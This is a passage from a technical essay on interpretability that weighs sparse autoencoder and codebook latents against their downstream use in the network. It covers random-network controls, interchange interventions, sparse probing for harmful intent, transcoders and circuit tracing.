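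Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, had already gone further and removed the strengths. They inserted a *codebook*, a learned list of vectors called codes, after parts of the network. The codebook picks the *k* codes with the highest cosine similarity to the part's output and passes on their plain sum:

output = c₁ + c₂ + … (summed over the *k* chosen codes)

They then retrained the whole network with the codebooks in place. As in a binary autoencoder, vectors that select the same codes all give the same output. Here, though, the network passes that output on to later layers, so crossing a threshold changes the network's own computation.

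Codebooks are applied to the outputs of attention heads or feedforward blocks before those outputs enter the residual stream, so how much of the stream the chosen codes determine depends on which components have codebooks. If every head and block has one, the residual stream at a token is the token's starting vector plus a sum that the chosen codes determine completely. If only the attention heads have them, the feedforward blocks still add ordinary dense vectors.

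Tamkin and colleagues used the complete version on an artificial task. A machine with 100 states moved at random from each state to one of ten permitted successors, and a small transformer had to learn the permitted moves from sequences of digits. The original network made valid moves 96.8% of the time. With codebooks everywhere and one active code per codebook, this fell to 63.7%. Larger codebooks with 128 active codes raised it to 95.8%. So sets of codes without strengths can support the computation if the sets are large enough.

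In the one-code network, some codes were active for only one state of the machine. Replacing these codes in the feedforward blocks with those for another state shifted the predictions almost entirely to what should follow the new state. Replacing the codes in only one block had much less effect, so the network represented a state by a combination of codes across several layers. This is the most direct evidence that a network can compute using only which codes are active, because the codes in this network do not vary in strength.

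The evidence from natural language is less clear-cut. Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks only on the attention heads of a 410-million-parameter model, with eight active codes per codebook. The model's prediction loss rose from 2.41 to 2.74, about the same as that of a 160-million-parameter model without codebooks. Replacing one active code per codebook with a code for football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 47.5%, and replacing all eight raised it to 95%. But the eight replacements were copies of the same code, which multiplies its vector by eight and so has an effect something like raising the code's strength.

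Retraining also limits what we can learn about ordinary models from codebooks. In preliminary experiments, Tamkin and colleagues kept the language model's weights fixed and trained only the codebooks, and performance was significantly worse. The original network evidently relied on information that the nearest codes did not carry, and it had to be trained to work without that information.

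## Whether the code or its downstream use is the representation

The experiments with plateaus and codebooks tested whether a model's later layers respond to which latents are active. The results help decide whether a concept can be identified with a set of active latents only if a state must affect later computation to represent something. One could hold instead that an activation represents whatever it distinguishes, that the code is a readable list of those distinctions, and that how the network uses them is a separate matter.

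### The case for studying the code

To look for a concept with a classifier, a researcher first has to name the concept and collect examples of it, but an autoencoder requires neither. Peng and colleagues argue in their position paper that this difference explains why autoencoders do worse than simple methods at detecting or steering towards known concepts but do well at finding concepts that nobody had specified. The code also describes every input with the same list of latents, so researchers can compare texts that have no task in common.

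In one example, Rajiv Movva and others studied what makes people engage with news headlines. They encoded the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model directly. Whether the model that encoded the headlines uses the latents for anything doesn't matter here, because the study is about headlines. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the headlines for it directly and discard the activations, so a latent that misses some cases does little harm.

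A code can also record something before the network acts on it. Jack Lindsey and others (2025) had a language model write a rhyming couplet and inspected the model with a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Immediately after it, a latent for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit" were active, although the model wrote "rabbit" only at the end of the second line. Someone who had looked only at the next word would have missed this. But the claim that the model plans its rhymes is about the model, and Lindsey and others confirmed it by intervening on the model as well as examining the code.

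In *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a song about interpretability with long, serious annotations, Christopher Potts doubts that the search is as unconstrained as its supporters suggest. An autoencoder has a fixed number of latents, while the number of possible concepts is probably infinite, and no one has shown that training reliably finds the most prevalent ones. If no latent for a concept appears, the model may lack the concept or the autoencoder may have missed it. Researchers also adjust the set-up when the latents they expected fail to appear, which Potts considers informal supervision. These are good reasons not to treat the code as an inventory of the model's concepts, but they count less against using it to generate ideas to check.

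### The case for downstream use

Many philosophers distinguish carrying information from representing. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but nothing in the tree uses them as a record of its age. Bacteria that contain tiny magnets are a classic example of what use adds. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull the bacteria down along the Earth's magnetic field, away from surface water, whose oxygen harms them. The magnet's position correlates with both magnetic north and the direction of oxygen-free water. Fred Dretske used this case in 1986 to discuss what such a state represents. Ruth Millikan argued in 1989 that the answer depends on the state's consumers, the parts of the organism that use it to do their job. The bacterium's steering succeeds only if there is oxygen-free water in that direction, so on her account the magnet's position represents the direction of oxygen-free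 water.

The consumers of an activation in a language model are the later layers, not the encoder. A latent may track a property perfectly even if no later layer responds to that property.

Lewis Smith (2024) applies this idea to latents in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Paraphrasing Wittgenstein, he writes that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. Researchers usually interpret a latent from the texts that activate it most, which assumes that its meaning is the same everywhere and relates to the input. Smith's counterexample is a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. The variable has a definite role but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so a list of inputs would not reveal what it is.

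Smith also describes a real case from small Pythia models. In the circuits that handle relative clauses, some latents seemed to carry a noun's number (singular or plural), though the texts that activated them most suggested something more specific. He thinks this does not make their meaning in the circuit more specific, since they contribute only number there.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Its simplest example is a feedforward block that computes *x*² from *x* with ten hidden neurons. The output weights combine the ten hidden values into one number, so changes in the nine directions perpendicular to the weight vector don't affect the result. In a larger example, a block with 40,000 hidden neurons writes to 10,000 dimensions, so at least 30,000 of the hidden dimensions have no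 effect. An autoencoder trained only on the hidden values has no access to the output weights, so it will learn latents for those directions as well. Some of these latents will look interpretable because they still vary with the input.

This argument is strongest for the hidden layer of a single block. Directions with no effect should be rarer in the residual stream, because every later layer receives it. A commenter on the piece suggested that it contains no knockdown argument. The person who replied agreed, and said this is why the title doesn't say "is doomed".

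Failing to find a use for an activation is weak evidence that it has none, because it can affect the output hundreds of tokens later through attention. Effects alone also don't determine what an activation represents. An activation that makes the word "Paris" more likely might represent the capital of France, the Trojan prince or a place in Texas, and telling which requires looking at its causes. Functional accounts therefore usually say that use only partly determines content.

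Smith also raises the possibility that language models represent some things tacitly, in Daniel Dennett's sense that a system behaves as if it knew a rule although no part of it represents the rule. A chess program might always move its knights correctly through a collection of circuits and heuristics, without any state that stands for "knights move like this". If language models work this way for some things, there is no activation whose code or use we could examine to find them, which would be a problem for both sides.

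### Two test cases

The six-latent autoencoder worked through by hand earlier can show where the two views differ. Suppose the later layers respond only to the sum of an activation's first two coordinates, and the model writes "yes" if that sum is above 2 and "no" otherwise.

| Input | Activation | Active set | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2.0, 0.1, 0.2) | {1} | 2.1 | yes |
| Q | (0.1, 2.0, 0.2) | {2} | 2.1 | yes |
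| R | (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) | {1, 2} | 1.3 | no |
| S | (2.0, 1.5, 0.2) | {1, 2} | 3.5 | yes |

P and Q have no active latents in common but lead to the same behaviour. On the code-first view, they represent different things that this model happens to treat alike, as a clerk might send letters from France and from Spain to the same office. The activations differ, and a researcher may care about that difference. On the use-first view, the model has one representation, and the distinction between {1} and {2} comes from the researcher's description.

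Whether P and Q count as the same representation depends partly on how much later behaviour one includes. If another prompt made the later layers respond to the first coordinate alone, P and Q would differ in use too. A use-first account based on one task can therefore merge states that another task would separate. A use-first account that covers everything the later layers could do merges P and Q only when no continuation can separate them. The two views then still disagree, but about fewer cases.

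R and S have the same active set but lead to different outputs. Because the output depends on the latents' strengths, a use-first account has to count the difference in strength as part of what R and S represent. Someone who favours the full code can agree, since the code includes the strengths, which are 0.7 and 0.6 in one case and 2.0 and 1.5 in the other. The difference is a problem only for the claim that the active set alone is the symbol. A defender of that claim can say that R and S contain the same concept to different degrees. That reply works when the output also changes by degrees, but here the model writes "no" for one and "yes" for the other.

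In a well-known 2024 demonstration, Anthropic amplified latents related to the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, which then brought up the bridge in all its answers. For a prompt that already mentioned the bridge, those latents would presumably have been active without amplification, so amplifying them would have changed mainly their strengths. Potts points out that Anthropic did not compare the method with simple alternatives such as prompting, but the demonstration does show that a latent's strength can affect the output, at least when it is far above normal.

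### Latents from untrained networks

A readable code is enough to show what a network has learned only if a network that has learned nothing has an unreadable code. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders with *k* = 32 on each model and on several randomised versions of it. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they replaced every weight except the trained token embeddings, the vectors the model first uses to represent each token. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

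For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 latents, and the researchers scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test that Quirke and colleagues also used. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was larger in the smallest model.

Part of the explanation may be that a random network passes on structure that is already in its input. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions from a list, so that x = Dz with *z* sparse. Multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives

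Wx = (WD)z

The output is a sum of new directions weighted by the same sparse *z*. An autoencoder trained on the output could therefore recover the active sets of the input, even though *W* is random. A transformer is not a single matrix, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that a small random network with ReLU may preserve or even sharpen this structure. They leave open how much of their result this explains.

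Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* accepted the result but thought people were exaggerating its importance. ("Dead salmon" refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish.) Anthropic had already tried a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. Many of the latents each responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the rest. A latent for one token is the easiest to describe, so it gets a high score. One commenter argued that more complex latents, such as one for a token's position, would not appear in a random transformer.

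Heap and colleagues' own data support this reading. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomised models, latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, and that only the average description score fails to show it. The stability test of Gerasimov and colleagues, described earlier, also distinguishes trained models from random ones.

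The result still bears on what a symbol is, because in a random network the latent for "file" may be active on the right token every time, yet the network's predictions are useless whether or not that latent is active. Heap and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may be faithfully describing the simple computation that even a random network performs. On the code-first view, that would be enough for the latent to count as a representation. On a functional account, the activation carries information about the token but does not represent it, because no later layer has been trained to use that information.

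A set of active latents can reflect a real change in a model without those latents having any special status in the model. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) repeats its search for traces of fine-tuning with 32,768 random encoder directions, about 50 of them active at a time, and still detects the traces. It cites *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov and others, 2026) for the finding that random directions match trained dictionaries on interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing.

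Tests based on use have a similar weakness. A common test of this kind is the interchange intervention, which Potts explains with arithmetic. A model answers "2 * (3 + 5) =" with 16 and "3 * (2 + 1) =" with 9. To test whether one of its internal vectors holds the sum in brackets, we run the first problem but replace that vector with its value from the second. If the vector does hold the sum, the model should now answer 6, because it is computing 2 × 3.

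To choose what to swap, researchers often train a map between the network's activations and the variables in their hypothesis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if the map is sufficiently flexible, passing the test shows almost nothing about the network. With non-linear maps, interventions succeeded more than 80% of the time in randomly initialised models. Such maps could also match the smallest Pythia models to a standard task about indirect objects that those models cannot do.

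Potts replies that one should test such maps on new cases. In his group's experiments with linear methods, the structure they found in random networks did not generalise in any meaningful way. He concedes that this test may not be enough for very powerful non-linear methods. Linear interventions can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that swapping part of an activation can have exactly the intended effect on behaviour by opening a pathway that the model does not normally use. So an effect on the output is evidence of use only if the altered activation resembles what the model ordinarily computes and the method could not have created the effect itself.

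### What sparse probing tests

If a small set of latents stood for a concept, one might expect a sparse probe to work well on new kinds of input, because with only a few latents it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 and got negative results, which led the team to give autoencoders a lower priority.

Their task was to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also made some harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model only to find synonyms for the words in a harmful text. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A linear probe on the model's activations scored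 above 0.999 even on the new datasets.

The best single latents did worse. Probes with five or more latents came close on the original distribution but transferred less well to the new one, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Some of the information was missing from the code. On the new distribution, a linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the activations, and 0.039 lower after the researchers fine-tuned the autoencoder on chat data.

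In another large comparison, covering 113 classification tasks, Subhash Kantamneni and others also found that probes on latents generally did not beat probes on activations. Peng and colleagues explain that the code is computed from the activation, so it cannot contain more information than the activation does.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments do not test whether the decomposition is right. He argued that even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. Suppose, for example, that most harmful requests in the training data use role-play, and the autoencoder has a flawless latent for role-play. A sparse probe will rely on this latent because it predicts the labels, and will then fail on harmful requests without role-play. The failure comes from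 how the latents were chosen rather than from the decomposition. Marks thought a fairer test would let people select or exclude latents based on their meaning.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that the team had changed its priorities because of several failed applications and known defects such as absorption, not just the probing results. The size of the gap also counted against autoencoders. If a linear probe easily detects harmful intent and a handful of latents does not, either harmful intent is not one of the model's basic concepts or the autoencoder has failed to find it. In its original report, the team had already admitted it was less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should perform better on new distributions.

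Marks's logical point seems right. But whatever the cause of the gap, no small set of latents in these autoencoders marked harmful intent as well as one direction in the activations did. The probes on the latents could also use activation strengths, so a probe given only which latents were active would probably do no better. Still, the dispute doesn't favour identifying the representation with its downstream use rather than with the code. A linear probe can succeed with information that the model never uses, so its success doesn't show that harmful intent is a representation in the functional sense either.

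Joseph Bloom, who worked on the absorption study with Chanin, describes a test more relevant to this question. The researchers looked for 26 latents, one per letter, that causally mediate Gemma-2-2B's answers about first letters, but could not find such a set. Bloom attributed this to measurement error in the autoencoder, not to how the model spells.

In the DeepMind project, the code unexpectedly helped expose a flaw in the data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers corrected this before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too, since it would otherwise have learned to rely on the same difference. Kantamneni and others could find similar flaws by looking at the texts on which a linear probe scores highest, so the autoencoder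 was convenient here but perhaps not necessary.

### Methods that take later layers into account

Several methods keep a sparse code but incorporate some information about its downstream use. They differ in which inputs they would treat as having the same concept.

An *end-to-end autoencoder* learns to preserve the model's predictions, so it can discard differences that never affect them. In the example with P, Q, R and S, one latent could replace latents 1 and 2 if it measured the sum of the first two coordinates and its decoder direction were (0.5, 0.5, 0). It would reconstruct both P and Q as (1.05, 1.05, 0), which is far from either but has the right sum. If its threshold were 2, it would be active on P, Q and S and inactive on R, as the output requires. For such an autoencoder, inputs have the same concept if they make the same contribution to the output. The weakness is that the reconstructions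 may be unlike anything the model normally computes.

A *transcoder* predicts a component's output from its input, so in Potts's terms it approximates a computation, while an autoencoder approximates a representation. For the block that computes *x*², a transcoder only has to predict the number *x*², so latents for the nine directions without effect would not improve its prediction. It might still use different latents for different ranges of *x*. Two inputs have the same concept for a transcoder if the component gives the same output for both, whatever the rest of the network does with them. This is a narrower standard of use, because later layers may not use all of the component's output. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* lists both methods as improvements but doubts that the basic version of any public technique handles all of its counterexamples.

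Another option is to keep the autoencoder and describe each latent by what it promotes as well as what activates it. The simplest way is to multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into next-token scores, then list the tokens whose scores increase most. A latent in Smith's relative-clause circuits might seem to represent a particular kind of noun when judged by its inputs, but "plural" when judged by its effects, if it raises the score of "are" relative to "is". Judged by effects alone, a latent for questions about the capital of France and a latent for the Eiffel Tower would have the same concept if both mainly promoted "Paris". That seems wrong for many purposes, so effects work better as an addition to input-based descriptions than as a replacement. The method also works less well in early layers, where most of a latent's influence passes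 through other components before reaching the output.

*Circuit tracing* covers both the causes and the effects of latents by following their influence from layer to layer. Lindsey and others traced how a model computes 36 + 59. One latent was active for results ending in 5 and another for adding a number near 40 to one near 50, and together they led to the answer 95. On this approach, a latent's concept is its role in the computation. A latent that seemed to mean "the number 5" based on its inputs would count as "last digit of the answer" if that was its role in the circuit. Smith's step counter would also count as a concept, although it matches nothing in the text.

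This is the fullest version of the use-first view, but it makes concepts more local. If the same latent has one role in arithmetic and another in dates, it stands for two concepts, and an active set would need a label saying which circuit it belongs to before we could tell what it means. Circuits also depend on the latents that tracing starts with. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives the example of blue and red squares and circles. As with the "red triangle" latent mentioned earlier, sparsity favours one latent for each combination of colour and shape. If the later layers respond to colour and shape separately, the circuit between these latents and the next layer will be more complicated than the computation it describes.

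One could respond that descriptions at several levels are useful, and that the tangle itself suggests colour and shape are the better units. Apollo Research has been trying a more radical solution, splitting the network's weights directly into parts that do different jobs, without first decomposing activations. The basic unit is then a mechanism, and two inputs have something in common when they rely on the same mechanism, even if no set of latents marks it.
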